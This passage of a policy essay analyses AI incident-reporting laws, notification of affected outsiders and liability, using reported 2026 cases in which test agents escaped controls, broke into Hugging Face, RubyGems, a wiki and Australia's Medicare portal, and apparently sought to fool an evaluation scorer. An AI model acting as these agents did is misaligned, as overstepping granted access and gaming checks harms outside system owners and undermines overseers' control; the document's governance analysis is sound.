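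Moran's bill is broader still. Its list covers behaviour that shows a model trying to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. It also covers dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks or help someone build a biological weapon. Developers mostly learn about such capabilities from internal evaluations, so the bill would make some test results reportable even if the test went as planned.

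### From the deadline to the fine

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore cannot delay the New York deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion from what its staff already know. Moran's seven days start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, which seems to require the developer to actually hold that belief.

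The OpenAI incident shows the difference. If the alert of 27 June gave responders enough information for a reasonable person to believe that the company had lost control of a model, a 72-hour deadline like the one in the FRONTIER Act would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the 72 hours started only on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, the report would have been due on 23 July. The earlier date is hard to justify because the responders had seen so little, but regulators will have to settle such arguments.

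All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest known breach, and even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report in that time. Incidents that contractors notice may also go unreported, because SB 53 puts the reporting duty on the company that trained the model. A contractor that sees the model escape during a test it is running has no duty of its own to report it.

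Short deadlines produce less accurate reports, as OpenAI's first statement in July suggests. It is sensible to ask for little at first and require corrections later. Moran's bill does this by requiring supplementary reports. In California and New York, a developer that discovers more after its first report "may" file an amended one but does not have to.

The first report in those states also requires very little detail. It must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved, but it need not explain the cause. An official could use it to decide whether to call the company, but another developer could learn little from it. Moran's form covers known safeguard failures and other causes, which are the details most likely to help others prevent a repeat.

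Other developers would not see the reports, which SB 53 exempts from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not provide for sending them to other companies. The office must publish anonymised, aggregated information annually from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement in July. If it had relied on California's annual report, it would have waited until at least January. These laws do much more to inform governments than to spread lessons through the industry, although spreading lessons was one of the main reasons for wanting a common duty.

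Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce subpoena records, investigate and order corrective action. SB 53 requires California's office to review developers' reports but gives it no comparable powers. The office also accepts reports from the public through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes. Hugging Face could have used the portal in July, but the office may choose whether to review reports from anyone other than a developer.

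The state fines are small for the companies that can face them. In both states, every developer above the computing threshold must report, but only those with revenue above $500 million can be fined, and $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. If the state has a one in four chance of discovering a concealed incident, the expected fine is at most $250,000, which would deter only a company that saves less than that by concealing it. But fines under Moran's bill would accrue daily, so a company that withheld a required report for 100 days could owe up to $200 million.

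The chance of detection may be lower than one in four. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI offers some support for this objection. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents of losing control of its agents but had told state investigators of more than 80. These are allegations, and not all of the incidents were necessarily successful attacks. But if the larger number is right, California learned the full count from an investigation. IBTimes UK reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition,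 and does not mention a failure to file a report under SB 53. Such reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed any.

### How far the duties reach into testing

The American laws do not exclude internal testing. SB 53's duty applies to "any critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, released or not, and the reporting form has a question about internal use. Most test incidents fall outside the duty because they do too little harm. In the EU, an incident can also fall outside the reporting duty because of the stage at which it occurs. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so the phrase does not easily cover a laboratory test that escapes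 by accident.

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face attack and to two hypothetical events, as if every measure had been in force in July 2026 and covered the models involved. In the first hypothetical event, a model lies to its testers during a sealed test of whether it will lie. In the second, an agent escapes a test and scans a third party's server for open connections, then stops without breaking in or causing damage.

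| Would a report be due? | SB 53 and RAISE | AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on Hugging Face** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Almost certainly |
| **Lie in a sealed test** | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| **Harmless scan of an outside server** | No | No | Arguable | Arguable |

The Hugging Face attack resembles the kind of event legislators feared when they wrote SB 53 and RAISE, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. But it injured nobody, and nothing in the accounts by OpenAI, METR or Hugging Face suggests damage close to $1 billion.

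The remaining clause covers deception. Its exception for tests probably would not apply, because ExploitGym tested whether agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The agents got round the company's network controls, and METR concluded that they were looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that taking over a server with a shared credential is not deception, and that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. They would find it harder to deny that the attack showed increased catastrophic risk, because a company statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". Still, a company acting in good faith could have decided that it owed no report. If one was due, California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks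 after OpenAI told the public.

The best-known AI incident of the year may fall outside the leading American law on AI incidents. OpenAI's takeover of a German-language wiki is a clearer case. On the public facts, it met none of the four descriptions, so SB 53 probably allowed the company to keep it from both the state and the public.

Whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the attack depends on which model was responsible. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and the attack was surely one. But about 95 per cent of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, and work on it looks like the research and testing that Article 2(8) excludes. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If that model was on the European market in July, the exclusion would not cover it, and OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report its part in the attack.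 It would be odd for the duty to depend on the roughly 5 per cent of agents that ran on a commercial product, when the victim could not tell them from the rest.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether it had lost control of the models. Most people would probably say it had. But according to Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued at the time that talk of "loss of human control" confuses autonomy with faulty rewards in a system doing a task that people had set it. She was making a point about public debate, but a company's lawyers could use the same argument to contest the duty to report. A definition that named the event, such as an agent entering a system without its owner's permission, would avoid this dispute.

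Moran's bill comes closer to that. It covers attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges", which describes the attack well. It excludes behaviour in a test only if the behaviour arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is bound to elicit hacking, but the test did not call for an attack on outsiders, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. A report would have been due by 27 July at the latest.

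The lie in the sealed test would not have to be reported under SB 53, RAISE or the FRONTIER Act, because all three exclude deception in tests whose purpose is to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because developers run such tests to find out whether a model will deceive them, and a law that made every lie they found reportable would reward companies for testing less. The exclusion would not cover a lie during an ordinary coding test, but the developer would still have to report that lie only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Moran's bill would require a report on the sealed test too if the model was already in production or the lie suggested that the model would deceive people in production. A lie that suggests this is the most informative kind of test result, but the developer would decide whether its own model's lie did so.

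The harmless scan falls outside the state laws and the EU rules because nothing serious came of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might count as a loss of control if the agent had got past a barrier. That would be harder to argue if a contractor had left the connection open, as happened in Anthropic's tests. Moran's bill covers attempts to gain unauthorised access. A scan can be the first step of such an attempt or idle exploration, and the server's owner would see the same traffic in all of these cases.

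### Near misses

If developers have to report only after serious harm, the government learns of a weakness too late to prevent that harm. At OpenAI, there were three earlier signs that nobody outside the company knew about: the message board that agents started in May, the user's access token that one of them used on 13 May, and the alert of 27 June. An official who had seen all three might have asked why agents under test could leave each other messages.

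Moran's bill has the most developed clause on near misses. A developer would have to report if one of the listed events was reasonably likely to occur and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, but something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it. The bill's examples are the conduct of a third party, a user's lack of skill or of bad intent, and "other fortuity". The clause doesn't require a report if a safeguard worked as intended.

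This is a clever way to limit reports, because it concentrates them where a developer's defences failed. The July attack shows how it might work. Hugging Face, a third party, locked out the last agents, and many others had stopped for reasons that METR could not establish. If the same had happened a day earlier, before the agents had got into anything important, OpenAI could hardly have credited its own safeguards. But the clause depends on the developer admitting that it was lucky, and most organisations prefer to believe that their precautions worked. Officials would also learn little about which safeguards work, because successes would go unreported.

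The main objection to requiring reports of near misses is that the reports could flood the regulator. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs. If one run in a thousand had contained an attempt to get round a safeguard, that would be 141 reports from one company's review of one kind of test. A company that feared a fine might report everything to be safe, and a small office could then miss an important report. Staff who write reports also have less time to fix the problems they describe.

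A government would receive far fewer reports if the duty covered incidents rather than individual runs. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, but a single report on the board would have been more useful than 1,200 reports on agents. California's figure for OpenAI is more than 80 incidents. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord had as many, the total would be about 480, which a modest staff could read. OpenAI's spokesman said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This defence is also a reason to collect the same information from all of them.

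Developers should probably have to report within days whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, whether or not it does any damage. This rule is easier to apply than one about catastrophic risk, and it covers harmless scans that might have led to a break-in. It would also have covered an episode on 20 September, when, according to California's complaint as IBTimes UK describes it, an agent in a training run escaped and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. There was little visible harm, but a regulator would want to know about the delay.

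Near misses that stay inside the company, like the lie in the sealed test, are less urgent but far more common. Developers could log them and summarise them regularly. California already has a channel that could carry these summaries, although its law sets very few requirements for what they include.

### Regular reports on internal use

Under SB 53, large developers that assess whether their own use of a model could lead to catastrophe must send a summary of the results to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. RAISE has the same requirement, but developers need the agreement of New York's office to use a different schedule. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal duty. The SB 53 and RAISE duties apply even if no incident has occurred, so they give governments more insight into companies before a release than any other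 part of current law.

It still leaves companies a lot of freedom. A summary of "any assessment" can be only as good as the assessment, and Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for how a developer manages these risks. SB 53 also does not define internal use. Staff who write software with an unreleased model are clearly using it, but a developer could argue that a model under evaluation is being tested, not used. On that reading, the summaries might leave out evaluations, which caused most of the trouble in 2026.

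Two papers from April 2026, before the July attack, propose ways to fill gaps in the laws. Delaney and colleagues begin with the period when a model is used only inside the company. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. During such periods, a model may also have more access to sensitive systems than a public product would. They recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, including an argument for why the deployment is safe. The report would cover harmful behaviour by the model and misuse by insiders, and examine the means, motive and opportunity for each threat.

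Evidence about a model's means to behave harmfully includes how well it writes software and whether it can hide its reasoning. Evidence about motive includes logs of past misbehaviour, cases where it cheated to earn a reward, and "honeypot" tests, which offer it a tempting chance to misbehave. Evidence about opportunity covers the model's permissions and how closely the company monitors it. Delaney and colleagues would publish a summary of this part on model behaviour but send the section on insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public list of defences against insiders could help an insider get round them.

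Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose specific questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Examples include how long agents usually run without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool its own monitors. Developers would update their benchmark results with every major internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. As in Delaney and colleagues' proposal, the public would get general summaries, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details.

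These questions would give a regulator specific answers to compare between companies. But Charnock and colleagues limit their proposal to models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, so it would not cover a model that was only ever tested. It would probably cover OpenAI's research model because some staff used it for research, not because it attacked anyone during a test. Delaney and colleagues apply "internal use" to unreleased models more generally, which is the safer definition for a law.

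Charnock and colleagues also concede that no confidentiality arrangement can fully remove a company's reluctance to disclose embarrassing practices. They reply that it is in developers' own interest to find such practices before they lead to an incident or a penalty, but a company can do that without telling a regulator. Their example of David Rein of METR is more persuasive. He spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with access can find weaknesses that the company does not know about and so could not report in a questionnaire.

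The same limit applies to the periodic summaries. A summary covering April to June would have reached California in July at the earliest, around the time of the attack. It could have mentioned the message board and the alert of 27 June, but not everything the agents had learned in training, because OpenAI worked out some of that only when it reviewed the records afterwards.

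## Notifying the outsiders an AI system has affected

When an AI agent breaks into a server, only the server's owner can repair it, not the government office that receives the incident report. The owner may not know that anything happened, and neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires the developer to tell them.

The owner of a system who is told about a break-in can fix the flaw, replace stolen passwords, look for other intruders who got in the same way, and add up the loss. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint against OpenAI, the July attack occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. An owner who wants to sue also has to know whose agent it was. Notice does not replace a report to the government, because each victim sees only its own break-in and cannot tell whether the same model broke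 in elsewhere.

### Finding the intrusion and tracing it to a model

To send a useful notice, a developer must first find the conduct in its logs, confirm that its model was responsible, work out who owns the affected system and get the details to someone there who can act on them. Each of these steps went wrong at least once in 2026.

The first difficulty is the size of the logs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began working back through about 50 petabytes of records from training and testing, month by month. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the search uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day, or at least 15 million dollars a month. After a broad search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine each remaining case. Sending a notice costs almost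 nothing by comparison, so most of the expense of this duty comes from finding out whether a notice is due. A small developer that had kept its logs would have far less to search.

The attack on RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code, shows how long this can take even when the victim notices at once. On 11 and 12 May 2026, unknown accounts uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages, and the maintainers closed new registrations for four days. A companion service, RubyDoc, automatically builds documentation for each uploaded package. The malicious packages contained instructions that made RubyDoc's servers run code and fetch documents that anyone could have read on British local councils' websites.

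TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that on 12 May the agents also tried to steal the keys that let users publish packages, using a flaw that came to light only in July. The RubyGems team found no evidence that anyone had obtained keys this way, but the outside researchers who studied the attack could not rule it out.

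Those researchers, from the non-profit Nightingale Collective, attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents four months after it happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* lists their evidence. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had opened 49 of the same files as the agents that took over the German-language wiki, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-page fetching service that the wiki agents had also used heavily. The "oai" label is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could have added it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki case most convincing, because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

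Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' role after the researchers brought it their findings. The company said the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", which describes the tasks fairly but not the methods.

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison thinks either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records or it knew and kept quiet, and he considers both bad. The first is quite plausible. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it was ranking cases for review by the type and severity of their effect on outsiders, and fetching public council documents would not have ranked high. The public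 evidence does not settle which explanation is right. In either case, RubyGems did not get a warning that might have let it fix the flaw about two months sooner.

Victims can't easily do this tracing themselves. A council whose documents the agents fetched would have seen ordinary requests from RubyDoc's servers and nothing that connected them to OpenAI. Hugging Face caught its intruder within days but still guessed wrongly about the model. The developer has the logs, so a duty to notify has to include some duty to trace. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential, and tracing would be easier if each agent had its own.

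A developer can also know what its agents did and not think it needs disclosing. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack through its usual security incident process but treated the wiki takeover as another case of misalignment, meaning that a model pursued its task in ways the developer had not intended. OpenAI had already described such behaviour in its research. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June without knowing whose agents they were. According to Fortune (2026), the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down.

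Whether the wiki's owner was told therefore depended on how the developer classified the event. OpenAI has since said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a security incident. This is another reason to define the duty to notify by what happened to the outsider's system.

### Finding the owner

One agent's conduct can affect several owners. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries to an FBI crime database into a log that anyone could read. The log also exposed one user's access key. The university needed to check its server and the user needed to replace the key, but a developer that considered only the website would probably have overlooked the user. Other agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher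 had built. A teacher is unlikely to have a security contact or to know what to do with a technical report.

Contractors complicate notification further. In one test run by the contractor Irregular, an OpenAI model reached the internet through a misconfiguration and found and used credentials to operate somebody's website. OpenAI wrote in its statement on the case that "affected third parties were notified", which leaves open who notified them and when. If a law puts the duty to notify on the developer alone, what the contractor knows may be lost. The simplest arrangement is probably for the contractor to tell the developer immediately and for the developer to be responsible for the notice.

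OpenAI was much quicker to notify a software supplier. Its agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the JFrog product that ran OpenAI's internal download service. OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July and, according to its timeline, had told JFrog about the flaw by 8 July. OpenAI could easily identify JFrog and needed the repair itself, neither of which is true when a developer's agent breaks into a stranger's server.

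### The Medicare portal

The best-documented notice of the year went to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal research model, which lacked the usual safeguards, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into Medicare's statistics portal.

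The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) turned these into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the case internally | 54 |
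| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's announcement appears in the press | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologises to a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

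The delay was 84 days rather than 83 if counted from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

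OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to disclose it. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have brought the notice forward to 15 August at the latest. Only better monitoring could have shortened the time to discovery.

The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address where the public can report security weaknesses, and Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Using that address fits OpenAI's policy for reporting flaws to other organisations, which is to check each finding, have a security engineer review it and then follow the recipient's own process for receiving reports where possible. That is a sensible way to report a flaw in a product, but OpenAI should have telephoned in this case because its model had already used the flaw to break in.

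The email's contents were also a problem. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, and said the model had read internal files and written a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But OpenAI's later public account, summarised agency by agency in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords. OpenAI took 18 days to correct this, unless it sent a private correction sooner.

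The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, and OpenAI notified all four between 10 and 24 September. These three cases were milder and harder to classify. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get round access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

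In its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded, "We also should have handled our response better." Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at the hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Not all of the delay was OpenAI's fault. News of the email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the country's cyber coordinator, so a legal duty on developers would work better if governments also gave them a contact they could reach at night.

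### OpenAI's notices to other organisations

OpenAI's notifications extended well beyond Australia. On 25 September the company announced that it had notified "dozens" of third parties and would send more notices as its review continued. An update on 30 September put the number at "over 100 organizations" as of 26 September. Zahn quotes the company's warning that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed".

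OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of the organisation's services. It says that when in doubt, it errs on the side of notifying. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* adds that OpenAI sends notices about misaligned behaviour that harmed a website in other ways, such as "agent spam", messages that agents post on other people's sites and that someone has to clean up. The owner of the German-language wiki would qualify for a notice on these criteria, which is an improvement on OpenAI's practice in the spring.

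The criteria are reasonable, and a legislator could sensibly copy them. But OpenAI wrote them after the event, applies them itself and can change them at any time. It also generally withholds the names of the organisations where it thinks they need protection, and lets them decide whether to go public. This is fair to the victims, who may not want to reveal a weakness, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether everyone who should have been notified was. A regulator with a confidential list of those notified could check, at least against complaints from organisations that had found the agents themselves.

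### What breach-notification laws require

No general law was written for an AI developer whose model enters someone else's system. The nearest rules cover data breaches and cybersecurity incidents. CNA notes that all 50 US states have a breach-notification law. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has two relevant articles. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a separate rule for publicly traded companies.

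| | US state breach laws | SEC rule | GDPR Article 33 | GDPR Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives notice** | The organisation that holds the data | A publicly traded company | The organisation that controls the data | The organisation that controls the data |
| **Who receives it** | The people concerned, sometimes a regulator | Investors, through a public filing | The data protection authority | The people concerned |
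| **What triggers it** | Exposure of certain personal details, such as a social security number | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A breach of personal data likely to create a high risk to people |
| **Deadline** | Varies by state | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | 72 hours after becoming aware of it, where feasible | "Without undue delay" |

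Breach notification laws mostly put the duty to notify on the organisation that suffered the breach. When OpenAI's agents copied private material from Hugging Face, any duty to tell the affected users fell on Hugging Face. This makes sense for ordinary crime, because criminals can't be expected to notify their victims. But an AI developer is a known company with records of what its model did, and it may be the only party that knows.

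A late notice from the developer can also delay all the notices that should follow it. If the database that Claude Opus 4.7 got into held Europeans' personal details, the 72-hour period under Article 33 would normally have begun only when the company that owned the database became aware of the breach, which may well have been when Anthropic told it. Until then, the people in the database would have gone uninformed without anyone missing a deadline.

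The state laws and the GDPR do not cover intrusions that involve no personal data. On OpenAI's account, these include the Medicare portal intrusion, in which the model took statistics, internal files and credentials but no individual's records. They also include the RubyGems attack and the wiki takeover. Australia's own data-breach scheme is also limited to personal information, and it binds the organisation that holds the information. The SEC rule has no such limit, but it requires disclosure to investors, not to the owner of the server, and a break-in that seriously disrupts a small organisation will rarely be material to a large company's investors.

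The laws fit better when a developer loses data that people entrusted to it. Financiarul's *OpenAI a notificat că agenții săi AI au trecut de controale* reports at least 53 cases in which agents took images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and moved them to outside hosting sites. The users had agreed to let their data be used for training, but OpenAI admitted that moving the images went beyond proper use. If any of those users were in Europe, the GDPR could require OpenAI, which controlled the data, to notify the data protection authority and perhaps the users. Most American state laws would not require notice for an ordinary photograph.

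Existing law contains one useful precedent. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that processes data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, and many state laws have a similar rule for companies that store data belonging to someone else. A duty on AI developers would go further by requiring them to notify organisations they have no contract with.

### Whether notice reduces harm

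The best-known study of breach-notification laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). Because American states adopted these laws at different times, the study could compare changes in identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between states with a law and states without one yet. It covered 2002 to 2009 and controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6.1 per cent on average.

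This effect is modest. The study estimated that at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts came from companies' data breaches, so the reduction in all identity theft would be roughly 2 per cent. An earlier version, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. The complaints are also an imperfect measure, since many victims never complain and many do not know how a thief got their details. However, companies that had to notify customers in one state often notified customers everywhere, so people in states without a law benefited too. That would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

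The larger problem with applying the study to AI incidents is that it measured the effect of laws requiring breach letters to consumers, who can watch their bank accounts but cannot repair the company's server. The laws may also have worked by making companies more careful, because a letter to every customer is embarrassing, and the study could not separate this effect from that of consumers' own precautions. A private notice to one server owner would embarrass a developer much less.

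Experiments with warnings to server operators are a closer comparison. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric and colleagues, describes one from 2014, run after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The researchers found servers that still had the flaw, emailed a randomly chosen group of their operators, and delayed the emails to the rest. About a week later, operators in the first group had repaired 39.5 per cent of their servers, against 26.8 per cent in the other group.

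In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) compared ways of warning the owners of vulnerable computer systems. Detailed warnings sent directly to the owners worked best, leading an additional 11 per cent of contacts to act compared with a group that received no warning, but most owners still did nothing. Warnings sent through national cybersecurity teams were less effective.

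This is decent evidence for direct, detailed notices, and it suggests that a developer should not rely on a government agency to pass the message on. But these emails warned of a possible weakness, whereas a developer can tell an owner that somebody has already used it, which owners would probably take more seriously. Services Australia began assessing OpenAI's email as soon as its staff found it, though one agency's response is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

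### Objections and the practice for software flaws

Developers may reasonably worry that an early notice could name the wrong cause or send a small organisation looking for damage that isn't there. But waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either. OpenAI's first message to Services Australia was wrong or incomplete about credentials even after four weeks of preparation. As with reports to governments, a short first notice with compulsory corrections seems better. It should include the facts an owner can use at once (the times, the addresses the traffic came from, how the system got in, and any files or credentials involved) and a plain statement of what the developer has not yet checked.

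Too many notices could also cause recipients to miss the important ones. Any server on the public internet receives automated scans constantly, and a letter about each would be useless. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) mentions reports of more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website by agents. One notice could cover all of them. A sensible threshold would require notice when an agent entered, altered or slowed a system without permission, or when a failed attempt revealed a weakness that the owner could fix. The attempt on RubyGems' keys would qualify even if it failed. Harmless scans belong in reports to governments instead.

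The most serious objection is that a notice may alert criminals to a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. Security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw promptly tells the software's maker in private, and they agree on a period for repairs, often 90 days, before the details are published. This largely answers the objection, since a private notice to a server's owner does not make the flaw public.

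Notification is harder when thousands of organisations run the same faulty software. If OpenAI had explained the Artifactory flaw to every company that used the product, somebody would almost certainly have leaked it. The AI developer should therefore tell the software's maker about the flaw first. It should still quickly tell any owner whose system its agents entered about the break-in, and advise them on how to limit the damage until a repair is ready. The technical explanation can follow afterwards.

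The parties also need to agree on when to go public. The documents tabled in Canberra show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. A short delay for repairs is reasonable, but either side may want a longer one to avoid embarrassment. Coordinated disclosure limits such delays by setting a publication date that the software maker cannot postpone indefinitely. A notification law could adopt the same rule and let the owner ask for more time only to finish a repair.

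## Who is liable today for harm done during a test

The owner of a damaged server can learn from a prompt notice whom to sue, but also needs a legal ground for the claim. Courts have decided hardly any cases about developers of general-purpose AI, so for now liability depends on rules that judges and legislators made for other problems, such as burst reservoirs, faulty goods and human hackers.

An invented case helps compare these rules. A Californian developer tests how well an unreleased model can hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. During the test, an agent gets onto the open internet, breaks into a small web-hosting company's server, deletes files and knocks the server offline for two days. The hosting company spends $40,000 on investigation and repairs and loses $60,000 in sales. One of its customers, an online shop, loses another $25,000 because shoppers can't reach its website.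 Nobody at the developer intended this, and neither victim has a contract with the developer.

A developer can't avoid liability just by blaming the model. American agency law treats a computer program, even one called an "AI agent", as a tool of whoever uses it, as Dickinson Wright explains. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer its website's chatbot gave a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot itself was responsible. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm.

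### Negligence

Negligence is probably the hosting company's best claim. The company must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

The duty of care is the easiest part to establish. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. This duty extends to anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms cannot bind people who never agreed to them, and an internal test has no customer who could take on that responsibility.

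In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on how English law treats unintended harm caused by AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the UKJT thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses, because the model has so many possible uses that the developer may be unable to foresee a particular one. That reasoning carries little weight here, because the developer itself chose the use when it told the model to hack.

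The parties would mostly argue about breach, and a court would ask what a reasonable developer would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that failure to follow industry safety standards is strong evidence of negligence, but few settled standards existed for containing AI agents when these tests began. Still, developers had warning by 2024, when van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a computer worm during a test. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines, and they thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. After the published incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to call such an escape unforeseeable.

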